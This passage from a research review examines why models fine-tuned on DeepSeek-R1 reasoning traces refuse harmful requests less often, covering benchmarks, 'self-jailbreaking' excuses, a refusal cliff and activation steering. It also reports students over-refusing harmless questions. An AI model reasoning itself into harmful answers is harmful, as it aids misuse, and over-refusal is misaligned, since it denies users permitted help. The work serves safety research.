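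The jailbreak results are less informative because the Qwen instruct models already failed on almost nine prompts in ten. The safety rates of the two 32-billion-parameter students still fell by more than half. OpenThinker-7B's rate rose by 1.75 points, which could be chance. Its few refusals are also less reassuring because GPT-4o judged the reasoning trace unsafe in every case where the answer was safe. By comparison, about two fifths of the distilled Llama's safe answers followed a safe trace.

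In a longer version of the paper from 2025, Zhao, Sui and colleagues also tested R1, which refused 95.6 percent of the StrongReject requests. The students trained on open data therefore refuse about half as often as either the model they started from or R1, which generated their reasoning traces.

### Following instructions

The students also became worse at following harmless instructions. s1.1-32B fell from 77.3 to 37.3 percent on IFEval. Zhao and colleagues report this in their text as a 47.38 percent decrease, but the scores in their table show a drop of 39.9 points, or 51.7 percent of the original score. OpenThinker-7B lost about half of its original score and OpenThinker-32B about 30 percent.

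A distilled model can interpret a request correctly and still fail this test. In one of the paper's examples, the user required a particular closing phrase. The distilled Llama's reasoning identified what the user wanted and set out five sensible steps, but the model then put an extra "the" in its last sentence. Zhao and colleagues think the reasoning deals mainly with the content of a request and too little with the formatting.

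Long traces seem to be part of the problem for s1.1. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 67.1 to 43.8 percent. When GPT-4o condensed the traces and s1.1 answered from the summaries, the score rose to 69.6 percent, and its IFEval score recovered to 54.2. GPT-4o may have corrected some mistakes while summarising, but s1.1 had evidently retained most of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's knowledge. However, the summaries raised its refusal rate only from 49.4 to 54.0 percent.

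The loss of refusals doesn't closely track the loss of instruction-following either. OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B started from the same model and refuse about equally often, but OpenThinker-32B scores 17 points higher on IFEval. A general decline in instruction-following would also be an odd explanation for why models comply with harmful requests more often.

### The OpenThoughts project's own tests

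The OpenThoughts project reported that its own models lost safety. Guha and colleagues tested three generations of OpenThinker on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, with GPT-4o scoring each response for harm. They counted only responses with the maximum score of 5. They also measured over-refusal on the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest.

| Model | Training examples | Teacher | HarmBench, % harmful | XSTest, % refused |
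|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | (starting checkpoint) | none | 14.5 | 4.4 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | R1 | 36.8 | 4.4 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | about 1 million | mostly R1 | 42.8 | 2.4 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | QwQ-32B | 55.5 | 5.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | about 800,000 | R1 | 30.5 | 2.4 |

The first R1-trained generation gave fully harmful responses two and a half times as often as the instruct model it started from. The second was trained on almost nine times as much data and scored 6 points higher, but this difference is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance. The third generation's rise of nearly 13 points is more than three standard errors.

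None of this came with a clear reduction in over-refusal. The XSTest scores correspond to between 6 and 14 refused prompts out of 250, with no trend, and OpenThinker3-7B did worst on both tests.

Guha and colleagues see a clear trade-off between reasoning ability and safety. Across their three models, safety fell as scores on AIME 2024 rose from 29.3 to 60.7 and then 69.0 percent. But R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 51.3 percent of those problems, far more than OpenThinker-7B, and was somewhat less harmful. The two aren't a matched comparison, because R1-Distill-Qwen-7B began from a mathematics base model, but the result suggests that better reasoning need not bring more harm. The scoring rule may also exaggerate the trend. If two models comply equally often, the more capable one will probably write more complete answers and receive more maximum harmfulness scores.

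### A thousand examples or a hundred thousand

s1.1-32B and OpenThinker-32B show most clearly how little data it takes to weaken refusal. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and learned from R1's traces, but OpenThinker-32B had 114 times as many examples. As a share of OpenThinker-32B's loss on StrongReject, the loss in s1.1-32B was

(95.0 − 49.4) / (95.0 − 46.0) = 0.93

Training on a thousand examples thus reduced safety about as much as training on 114,000. The remaining difference of 3.3 points is only about one standard error, even assuming all 480 responses were independent. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, also found a large loss of safety in the 7-billion-parameter s1.1, although its training data contained none of the phrases the model often used to excuse harmful requests.

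Comparing the amount of text leads to the same conclusion. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the traces in s1K-1.1 average 10,038 tokens, so the dataset has about 10 million in all. DeepSeek's dataset has roughly 4.3 billion, yet the Llama trained on it kept most of its refusals. Most of the loss of refusals seems to happen early in training rather than gradually with each additional mathematics problem, perhaps when the student learns to answer every prompt with a long attempt at solving it. Kou and colleagues also found that 64 traces were enough to teach the word "Wait".

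Developers therefore can't rely on a small dataset to prevent safety loss. A much larger dataset may also add little further harm, but the evidence for that is weaker. The two datasets differ in their questions and filtering as well as their size, and s1K-1.1 consists of unusually hard problems with very long solutions. A better test would train one model on nested subsets of a single dataset and measure refusals after each. Guha and colleagues trained models on samples ranging from 316 examples to more than a million, but they used them to study reasoning and reported safety only for finished models.

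### The effect of the teacher

OpenThinker3-7B learned from QwQ-32B, so its high HarmBench score shows that a student can lose much of its safety without learning from R1. QwQ was not obviously unsafe itself. It refused 95.0 percent of StrongReject requests in Zhao and colleagues' tests, nearly the same share as R1.

The table doesn't establish that QwQ's traces do more damage than R1's, because the project changed much else between the second and third generations. It chose new sources of questions, used 16 answers to each question, and stopped filtering the answers. Guha and colleagues ran a fairer comparison of teachers for reasoning. They trained the same Qwen model on equal numbers of traces from R1, QwQ and Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, and kept the rest of the recipe fixed. Testing those trained models on HarmBench would show how much the teacher matters for safety.

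The s1 and s1.1 datasets offer another way to test R1's effect on safety, because they pair the same questions with reasoning traces from Gemini and R1 respectively. There seems to be no published comparison of the safety of the two resulting models. R1's traces average 10,038 tokens and Gemini's 5,058, so a difference in safety could come from length as easily as from R1's manner of reasoning. If both models lost about the same amount of safety, that would be good evidence that neither R1's manner of reasoning nor the extra length of its traces is responsible.

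### Models that kept their safety

Training on R1's traces doesn't always make an instruct model less safe. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five instruct models on examples from AM-DeepSeek, an open collection of mostly R1-written traces in mathematics, code and general reasoning. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. GPT-4o-mini then judged the models' final answers to 300 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI set.

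| Starting checkpoint | Training examples | Harmful before, % | Harmful after, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 10,000 | 10.0 | 20.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10,000 | 13.3 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, first run | 24,000 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, second run | 10,000 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24,337 | 12.7 | 5.0 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 24,337 | 34.0 | 30.7 |

Harmful answers about doubled in the two smaller Qwen models but became no more common in the others. The Gemma and Ministral results are weak evidence of safety because training damaged those models' reasoning. Ministral's score on AIME 2024 fell from 26.3 to 2.9 percent, and a model with such damaged reasoning may give fewer harmful answers because it gives fewer competent answers of any kind.

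The 14-billion-parameter Qwen is a better counterexample. Its score on graduate-level science questions rose by 6 to 8 points, and it was no more harmful after either run. Size alone can't explain this, because the 32-billion-parameter OpenThinker and s1.1 lost about half of their refusals. LoRA may have helped by limiting how far the model could change, though it did not protect the smaller Qwen models. The runs at 14 billion also used different settings from those at 3 and 7 billion, so the cause is unclear.

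Training on mathematics alone appears to reduce safety less than training on R1 traces. When Zhu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen on 10,000 examples from MetaMathQA, whose step-by-step solutions have no think tags, harmful answers rose from 10.0 to 12.7 percent, compared with 20.3 percent after training on the R1 traces. The two datasets differ in subject and length as well as style, so the result does not show that the traces' wording caused the difference.

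Other ordinary mathematics datasets had similarly small effects. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, fine-tuned eight open models on three of them and measured average increases in harmful compliance of 0.9, 1.0 and 5.0 points. The largest increase came from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems with worked solutions. Results for individual models ranged from a slight decrease to an increase of 14 points.

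They then tested whether the style of reasoning in a solution matters when its length stays about the same. GPT-4o-mini rewrote longer GSM8K solutions in two versions, one with added shortcuts, such as looking for easy confirmation of a first idea, and one with shortcuts removed. Training on the version with shortcuts raised harmful compliance in all eight models, by about 15 points on average. Training on the other version lowered it in five of the eight, though it rose by 29 points in Mixtral. Long solutions to harmless problems can therefore affect safety very differently depending on the reasoning habits in them. R1 did not write these solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how far its own traces teach the same shortcuts.

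## How does a distilled model reason its way to a harmful answer?

Models trained on R1's reasoning traces often identify a request as harmful, then generate a reason to answer it anyway. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking because the model's own reasoning leads it to comply, without any attempt by the user to trick it.

In one example, a user asks s1.1-7B for a strategy for stealing card details from a shop's customers. The model writes that this is a serious crime and that it needs to be careful. It then asks, "Maybe the user is a security professional trying to test defenses?" It objects that the strategy would involve the attacker, and guesses instead that the user works for the shop and wants to protect it. Nothing in the request supports either guess. The model still answers with a plan for stealing the card details.

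In other traces the model supposes that the question is hypothetical, that the user is a novelist or a student, that an answer might do some good, or that the law might allow an exception.

### How common it is

Yong and Bach gave nine reasoning models the 313 harmful prompts in StrongReject and limited each reasoning trace to 500 tokens. GPT-5 scored the final answers for harm from 1 to 5, and every score above 1 counted towards the attack success rate (ASR). This threshold is low, since an answer could score 2 for a single useful detail. Guha and colleagues counted only answers with the maximum score.

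GPT-5 also searched the traces for self-jailbreaking sentences. To check the results, Yong and Bach labelled 250 traces by hand, containing nearly 8,300 sentences. When GPT-5 flagged a trace, it was right 93.9 percent of the time, and it found 93.0 percent of the traces that contained such a sentence.

The original models had attack success rates below 5 percent, and their reasoning versions had rates between 60 and 95 percent. For s1.1, which started from Qwen instruct models, these figures compare the same models before and after reasoning training. The two R1-distilled models in the test were probably compared with models they were not trained from. The paper identifies the originals only as Qwen and Llama-3.1, but their low attack success rates suggest they were instruct models, which DeepSeek did not start from.

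Depending on the model, 20 to 60 percent of the harmful answers followed a trace with at least one self-jailbreaking sentence. In the rest, the model complied without any such excuse, and Yong and Bach acknowledge that other mechanisms may explain those cases. The 500-token limit adds some uncertainty because it captures only the beginning of what such a model would normally write. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, s1.1-32B wrote traces of roughly 2,700 tokens on StrongReject when left to finish. The rest of a trace might have contained more excuses or a return to refusing.

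In more than 85 percent of the self-jailbreaking cases, the trace correctly describes the request as harmful or illegal. This figure partly reflects the definition, because the instructions to GPT-5 described self-jailbreaking as something a model does when it clearly understands the harm. In a separate test that avoids this problem, Yong and Bach asked three of the reasoning models directly whether each prompt was safe or unsafe, and the models answered "unsafe" 95 to 99 percent of the time. All the prompts were harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100 percent. Still, the models evidently can label these requests correctly, which Yong and Bach take as a sign that the models have not simply forgotten their safety training.

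Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, gave the same name to a broader pattern in the same month. They ran several models on 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts and counted a harmful answer as self-jailbreaking whenever the trace had first identified a risk. By that definition, self-jailbreaking accounted for 93.7 percent of R1's failures. They then sorted the cases by how the model got past the risk:

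| Model | Reinterpreted the request as harmless | Answered with a warning | Got lost in faulty logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 40.9% | 57.0% | 2.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 39.2% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.9% | 59.0% | 4.2% |

Only the first column closely matches the excuses that Yong and Bach describe. For R1, it accounts for about 38 percent of all failures (0.937 × 0.409), which is within Yong and Bach's range. The two tests differ, however, because many WildJailbreak prompts include a cover story, so the model has less need to invent an excuse. In most cases, the model identified the request as harmful but treated a warning as sufficient.

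### Compliance and perceived harmfulness

Yong and Bach also looked at what happens inside s1.1-7B when it writes an excuse. They used directions in activation space, which, like the one for longer or shorter reasoning, capture the average difference between a model's activations in two situations. To find a direction for compliance, they gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 100 questions from XSTest with system prompts telling it either to help with everything or to refuse everything. For each layer l, they then subtracted the average activations of the refusals from those of the helpful answers:

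v_l = mean(h_l, complying) − mean(h_l, refusing)

They found a direction for perceived harmfulness in the same way, with system prompts telling the model to classify every question as unsafe or every question as safe. They took both directions from the instruct model because it follows system prompts better than s1.1 does.

To see how far a model's state at some point in a trace lies along a direction, they computed a projection score:

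score_l = ⟨h_l, v_l⟩ / ‖V‖

Here h_l is the model's activations at the last token of a sentence. The brackets mean multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. V joins the directions from all layers into one long vector, and ‖V‖ is its length. Dividing every layer's score by the same ‖V‖ keeps the scores comparable across layers. A higher compliance score means the activations look more like those of a model about to help.

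The two directions are nearly independent, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yong and Bach asked the model to classify a harmful request as safe or unsafe while they changed its activations. The model refused to do the task when they pushed its activations away from compliance, and answered that the request was safe when they pushed them away from perceived harmfulness.

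They then measured both scores before and after self-jailbreaking sentences in 102 hand-labelled cases. For comparison, they kept the trace up to each of these sentences and had the model rewrite the sentence until GPT-5 no longer found an excuse in it.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
| Rewritten without an excuse | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

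Every kind of excuse made the model more compliant and lowered its internal estimate of the harm, while an ordinary sentence in the same place did neither. Assuming a hypothetical situation raised compliance the most (+4.4), and assuming good intentions lowered the harm estimate the most (−4.1).

These measurements concern the model's internal state, not its answer. A sentence about a student doing research might well lower any reader's estimate of harm a little, whether or not it decides the outcome. Yong and Bach ran two further experiments that bear on the answer itself. When they appended excuses written by s1.1-7B to harmful prompts, the original Qwen instruct model and models from other families complied, so the excuses work on models with no reasoning training.

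In the other experiment, they let s1.1-7B write its excuse and then steered it by adding a multiple of the perceived-harmfulness direction to its activations at every later token. Without steering, about 90 percent of the answers got a harm score of 3, meaning an accurate outline with some specific details. Refusals became more common as the multiple increased. Subtracting the compliance direction had a similar effect. The model can therefore still refuse after writing an excuse, although strong enough steering might produce refusals no matter why the model had complied.

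One of Yong and Bach's results suggests that excuses are only part of the cause of harmful answers. At the last token of the prompt, before s1.1-7B has written anything, its compliance score is already much higher than that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Excuses also don't always lead to compliance. When Yong and Bach retrained the model with some safety examples, about 37 percent of its safe responses still had a self-jailbreaking trace. An excuse seems to do the most damage when the model is already inclined to comply.

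### The refusal cliff

Another account puts the failure at the very end of the trace. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates the probability of a refusal:

P(refusal) = σ(w · h + b)

The weights w and the constant b are learned, and σ converts any number into a probability. They applied the probe at every token of the trace. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the estimated probability rose gradually on harmful requests and levelled off about as high as in safer models, then fell sharply at the last few tokens, around the tag that closes the trace. They call this drop the refusal cliff. Safer reasoning models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

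Yin and colleagues traced the cliff to a small number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They tested each head's output separately with the probe and found that most heads made little difference, while a few strongly lowered the estimate. Switching off the 3 percent of heads that lowered it most cut the two distilled models' attack success rates on JailbreakBench, a set of direct harmful requests, from about 32 and 31 percent to below 10 percent. They caution that these heads may also serve other functions, and that switching off too many can make the output collapse.

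It is less clear that the probe measures an intention to refuse. Its training examples of refusals came from AdvBench's harmful requests and those of ordinary answers from general conversations, so it could separate them by topic alone. The high plateau might then mean only that the model detects that it is writing about something dangerous, which would agree with Yong and Bach's finding that the models recognise harm. The effect of switching off the heads is better evidence because it appears in the answers.

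Yong and Bach find that compliance rises in the middle of the trace, while Yin and colleagues find that the signal for refusal persists until a cliff at the end. These findings may be compatible, since the two studies used different models and measures. Yin and colleagues also rescaled traces to a common length, and averaging over many of them would hide a dip after a single sentence. Both accounts could be right if the excuse appears early in the trace and the attention heads respond to it when the model starts its answer. Removing the excuses and checking whether the cliff disappears would test this. The cliff might also occur in traces with no excuse, which would help explain the failures that self-jailbreaking doesn't account for.

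### The first word

In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) place the failure at the start of the response. They compared three R1-distilled models with instruct models from the same families, tracking a direction in the models' activations associated with refusal. This refusal signal was fairly similar in both groups while the models read a harmful request. At the first generated token, it stayed strong in the instruct models but dropped in the distilled ones. The drop was large in the distilled Llama 8B and Qwen 14B, but much smaller in Qwen 7B.

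Some of this contrast is unsurprising, because an instruct model's first token may already begin a refusal, while a distilled model's first token begins a trace. Yang and colleagues' intervention is more informative. When they forced the trace to open with a single safety-related word, such as "Safety", the attack success rate on StrongReject fell from 37.4 to 4.5 percent for the Llama and from 49.2 to 20.1 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. The eight-token opening "Let's think about safety first." worked less well than the single word.

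Without intervention, the models nearly always open with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they end up refusing, so the opening word alone can't determine whether they comply.

The rest of the first sentence may matter more. Zhao and colleagues had models answer from GPT-4o's summaries of the models' traces, and also tried putting the original first sentence back in front of the summary. The table gives the percentage of StrongReject requests the models refused.

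| Model | Before distillation | Full trace | Summary | Summary with original first sentence | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 95.2 | 37.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 | 79.8 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 95.0 | 46.0 | 65.0 | 52.3 | 88.5 |
| s1.1-32B | 95.0 | 49.4 | 54.0 | 52.3 | 64.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 95.6 | 89.2 | 93.5 | 92.3 | 99.2 |

Restoring one sentence cancelled all of the summary's benefit in OpenThinker-7B and two thirds of it in OpenThinker-32B. Zhao and colleagues discuss the first sentence only as an aid to accuracy, but it seems to harm safety.

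One possible reason is that the models begin by treating the request as their own task. The s1.1 traces in Yong and Bach begin with "Alright, so I need to outline" or "Okay, so I need to figure out how to", which is a natural way to begin a mathematics problem. But a trace in Zhao and colleagues about turning a deodorant can into a flamethrower begins "Okay, so someone wants to know" and gives reasons to refuse. These are only a few examples, and QwQ-32B complied with one request after beginning "Okay, the user wants me to", so the idea needs a proper test.

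### Skipping, shortening and lengthening the trace

If a model's reasoning trace leads it to answer harmful requests, removing the trace should restore refusals. Jiang and colleagues tested this on all six of DeepSeek's original distilled models, giving each model an empty trace, a fixed one-line trace, or a trace that it could not end early. To keep the trace going, they deleted the closing tag whenever the model wrote it, optionally replacing it with "Wait", until they had done this ten times or the trace had reached 10,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of safe responses on StrongReject.

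| Model | Normal trace | No trace | One-line trace | Forced longer trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 19.2 | 95.2 | 71.2 | 31.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.4 | 99.7 | 94.2 | 42.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.6 | 99.7 | 98.1 | 61.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 42.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 73.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50.5 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 76.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 55.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 86.9 |

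When they answered without a reasoning trace, all six models were safe on at least 95 percent of requests. Part of the gain is automatic, because the judge read the trace as well as the answer and an empty trace can't be unsafe. But unsafe traces with safe answers made up less than a quarter of normal responses across these models and R1, so most of the improvement over the smaller models' normal scores must come from safer answers.

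The one-line trace began with "Okay" and included a claim that the model could answer "without thinking much". It contained no warning and, if anything, encouraged an answer. Five of the six models were still safe at least 94 percent of the time, so an opening in R1's style is not enough to make them comply. They seem to need a longer trace in which they work on the request.

Zhao and colleagues judged only the answers, and they tested students whose starting checkpoints had refused reliably. An empty trace restored about 73 percent of the refusals that OpenThinker-7B had lost, 87 percent for OpenThinker-32B and 34 percent for s1.1-32B. The share for s1.1-32B, for example, is

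(64.8 − 49.4) / (95.0 − 49.4) = 0.34

Yong and Bach say that skipping the reasoning trace helps because self-jailbreaking can't happen without one. This explains why some refusals came back, but not why s1.1-32B failed to recover two thirds of those it had lost, unless the model moved its reasoning into the answer. Fine-tuning seems to have made s1.1-32B more willing to answer even before it starts to reason, as the compliance score of a smaller model in the same family also suggests.

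R1-Distill-Llama-70B, by contrast, refused 89.1 percent of WildJailbreak prompts with no trace and 28.3 percent with a normal trace. Llama 3.3, the original model, refused only 19.5 percent, so removing the trace can hardly have restored its earlier caution. Perhaps refusals in DeepSeek's training data tended to come without a trace, so that an empty trace acts as a cue to refuse. The three students trained on open data, without DeepSeek's general conversations, refused less than 15 percent of the same prompts.

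Skipping the trace also reduces ability considerably. The 70-billion-parameter student's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 71.6 to 41.2 percent. OpenThinker-7B's fell from 39.0 to 16.0, though s1.1-32B's rose slightly.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, doubt that the reasoning trace does much to determine whether a model refuses. They studied Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, none of which DeepSeek distilled from R1. A probe on the first token of the trace could already predict whether the model would refuse. Given one prompt that the model went on to refuse and one that it answered, the probe ranked them correctly 84 to 95 percent of the time. The token's text alone was almost useless for prediction. However, the probe may partly be detecting how blatant a request is.

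Ri and colleagues also studied points where a trace switches between refusing and complying. They cut the trace before and after each switch and sampled 100 answers from each version. About 74 percent of the switches came when the outcome was already settled, meaning at least 95 percent of the answers fell on one side. This suggests that much of the visible debate does not affect whether the model complies.

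Models distilled from R1 seem to depend on their reasoning traces more than the models Ri and colleagues tested do. In those tests, turning the trace on changed the usual outcome for at most 30 percent of prompts. OpenThinker-7B's refusal rate on StrongReject differs by 42.5 points with and without a trace, so the outcome must change for at least 42.5 percent of requests. The two studies used different prompts, but the gap is large enough that it is risky to assume Ri and colleagues' findings also hold for models distilled from R1.

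### Is reconsidering to blame?

The evidence mostly points to causes other than R1's habit of going back over its steps. That habit is an obvious candidate because the reasoning trace contributes much of the harm, and a model that never settles on "this is illegal" can always generate a reason to continue.

Yong and Bach print a full 26-sentence trace in which s1.1-7B considers a request for help with a website promoting hate. "Wait" appears three times. The model first uses it to object that promoting hate is illegal in many places, then to challenge an excuse it has just made, that the site could be a mock-up for education. Only the third "Wait" leads towards an answer, by bringing up real extremist sites. Yong and Bach mark five sentences as self-jailbreaking, of which three start with "Maybe" and none with "Wait". When they steered the model towards perceived harmfulness partway through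 the same trace, it continued with "Wait, the original message was from someone who might be planning illegal activities" and refused.

Jiang and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they ran an experiment, forcing six models to reason for longer, often by inserting "Wait". Safety on StrongReject rose in all six, by 5.8 points in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 31.6 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The gains on WildJailbreak were smaller, from 1.6 to 12.4 points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the extra length gives a model the chance to reflect on what it has written. The judge may have been less accurate on such long texts, since the researchers had checked it only on responses of normal length.

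This result also helps to interpret the correlation between long reasoning and unsafe answers. Zhao and colleagues found that OpenThinker-7B's traces averaged about 2,400 tokens on StrongReject requests where it had become less safe than its starting checkpoint, and 1,400 where it had become safer. Jiang and colleagues also found that unsafe responses tend to be longer. Compliance may cause the length, since planning a detailed answer takes more words than deciding to refuse.

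Self-jailbreaking does not require R1's traces either. Yong and Bach found it in UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, which its developers trained on mathematics using only RL, although Qwen3's pretraining already included a lot of reasoning text.

A more likely cause is the habit of treating every prompt as a problem that has a solution. When a distilled model gets stuck on a mathematics problem, it helps to reread the question and try other interpretations until one works. When the request is harmful, the same habit leads the model to excuses for answering, such as that the user might be a novelist, a student or a security tester. The word "wait" can start or interrupt this search, but "maybe", which the distilled models also picked up from R1, seems more closely tied to the excuses. Researchers could test this by blocking each word in turn while the models respond to harmful requests, as they have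 already done with mathematics problems.

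## Is the weaker safety inherited from R1 or caused by fine-tuning?

Most of the evidence suggests that fine-tuning weakens the students' safety and that long reasoning weakens it further. Little evidence suggests that the students inherited permissiveness from R1. DeepSeek's own students did inherit some of R1's unusual answers to sensitive questions, but the clearest examples are refusals.

Each possible cause should produce different results. If students copy R1's permissiveness, their safety should move from the level of the starting checkpoint towards R1's, and a safer teacher should produce a safer student. If fine-tuning itself weakens refusals, harmless data from any source should be enough to do it, and a student could end up less safe than both its teacher and its starting checkpoint. If long reasoning lets a model justify complying with harmful requests, models that learned to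 reason without R1 should produce the same justifications. More than one cause can operate at once, since fine-tuning on R1's traces both changes the parameters behind refusals and teaches long reasoning.

### Less safe than both R1 and Llama

The scores that Zhou and colleagues published for the 70-billion-parameter Llama allow a simple test of copying. Suppose distillation moves a model's safety rate S some fraction a of the way from the starting checkpoint to the teacher:

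S(student) = S(start) + a × [S(R1) − S(start)]

If the student simply copied R1, a would fall between 0 (no change) and 1 (a perfect copy), so the student should always score between its original model and R1.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B, % safe | R1, % safe | Student, % safe | Implied a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench | 52.9 | 51.6 | 46.0 | 5.3 |
| Code interpreter | 70.4 | 49.6 | 43.2 | 1.3 |
| MITRE | 27.1 | 7.4 | 22.3 | 0.2 |

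Only the MITRE result fits the prediction. On AirBench, Llama 3.3 and R1 score almost the same, so the exact value of a means little, but the student scores 5.6 points below R1, or about six standard errors. On the code-interpreter test, it scores 6.4 points below R1, but this is only about two standard errors, so chance is harder to rule out. Zhou and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning damaged Llama 3.3's existing safety training.

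Copying could still explain the weaker safety, because DeepSeek generated the reasoning examples with a checkpoint that had not yet had harmlessness training and may have been much less safe than the finished R1. DeepSeek-V3 also supplied part of the general data. V3 can't explain both losses, since it scored lower than the student on AirBench but far higher on the code-interpreter test. The unfinished checkpoint might explain them, but there seem to be no published safety scores for it.

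The students trained on open data are a better test because those projects used R1 after its release. Zhao, Sui and colleagues found that these students refuse about half as many plain harmful requests as either R1 or the instruct models they started from. A mixture of the two models' behavior would not produce a refusal rate lower than both. The students learned from R1's solutions to mathematics, code and science problems, so they had little chance to learn when R1 refuses.

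### Fine-tuning on harmless data

The idea that harmless training can weaken refusals goes back to a 2023 paper by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* Yong and Bach summarise this line of work as showing that fine-tuning ordinary chat models on data unrelated to safety can compromise their refusals by changing parameters that the refusals depend on. The training loss on a mathematics trace has no term for harmful requests, so nothing in the training protects those parameters.

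Supervised fine-tuning seems to disturb unrelated behaviour more than RL does. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. They fine-tuned one on correct traces written by Qwen3-32B and trained the other using RL with rewards for correct answers. The last column averages four tests of ordinary language use, including IFEval.

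| Model | AIME 2024, % | IFEval, % | Four non-reasoning tests, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 13.0 | 69.2 | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuned on traces | 52.0 | 42.3 | 21.1 |
| Trained with RL | 55.7 | 70.0 | 53.2 |

The RL and fine-tuned versions both became much better at mathematics, but only the fine-tuned one became worse at following instructions. R1 was not involved. The two versions probably differ because RL reinforces text the model already produces, whereas fine-tuning makes it imitate text that another model wrote. Huan and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the model's token probabilities considerably more than RL did. The evidence from internal activations is less clear, because the fine-tuned version shifted more than twice as far as the RL version on mathematics but only slightly further on the non-reasoning tests (38.2 against 36.9), where the damage appeared. They did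 not test refusals, so using this result as evidence that fine-tuning erodes safety relies on analogy.

Fine-tuning does not always seriously harm safety. In experiments by Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, fine-tuning a small Qwen model on short mathematical solutions reduced its safety much less than fine-tuning it on R1's traces, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen lost no safety even when trained on the traces. The harm evidently also depends on something about long traces, or on how much a model must change to learn them.

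Yong and Bach argue that forgetting is the wrong explanation, because self-jailbreaking models still recognise that a request is harmful and often write that they should refuse. But they also found that recognising harm and refusing depend on nearly independent directions inside the model, so fine-tuning could weaken the tendency to refuse without weakening the recognition of harm. That would fit the signs that s1.1 models lean towards compliance even before they start to reason.

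### Excuses that R1 did not supply

Yong and Bach searched s1.1's training data and found none of the words and phrases that often appear in the model's excuses, such as "maybe the user", "fiction", "hypothetical", "education" and "curious". The model therefore can't have copied its excuses word for word from that data. It could still have built them from habits in R1's traces, such as writing "maybe" and trying another interpretation of the question.

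This finding may not extend to DeepSeek's own distilled models. V3 generated some of their training traces under instructions to consider users' unstated needs, so those traces could well contain speculation about what users really want.

Models that learned to reason through RL alone should offer a cleaner test. Yong and Bach list two that make excuses of the same kind, but only one of them is independent of R1. A footnote to their list of models explains that NVIDIA trained Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B from an R1-distilled Qwen, so it could have acquired its excuses from R1's traces before the RL began. (The footnote adds that the R1-distilled Qwen came from an instruct model, whereas DeepSeek lists a mathematics base model.)

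Huan and colleagues trained the other model, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, from Qwen3-14B-Base using RL, with no fine-tuning on traces from R1 or any other teacher. It is a single example, and its base model had already seen reasoning text, but it suggests that the excuses need not come from R1. It doesn't show that RL removes refusals, because the base model had not been trained to refuse.

### Fine-tuning, RL and distillation compared

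In June 2026 Kini and colleagues compared models that had learned to reason through SFT, RL or distillation, but all three groups include models trained on R1's outputs. The SFT group consists of s1.1 models, which learned from R1's traces, as did the DeepSeek models in the distillation group. The RL group includes DeepScaleR-1.5B, an R1-distilled model with further RL. The study measured refusal of harmful requests only in the distillation group, so its comparison of all three groups covers only other behaviours.

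| Measure, average per group | Instruct | s1.1 (SFT) | RL | DeepSeek's students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score of text | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped responses, % | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Harmless moral questions refused, % | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
| Private data leaked after examples of refusing, % | 22.4 | 82.7 | 14.0 | 5.1 |
| Questions about events after training refused, % | 24.5 | 77.4 | 16.7 | 8.2 |

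DeepSeek's distilled models protected private data better than the instruct models, but they declined fewer questions about events too recent to be in their training data. They also gave more stereotyped responses. That increase comes almost entirely from the smallest distilled model, which had a rate of 39 percent, compared with 16 percent for the instruct model of the same size. The other three were each within one percentage point of their instruct counterparts.

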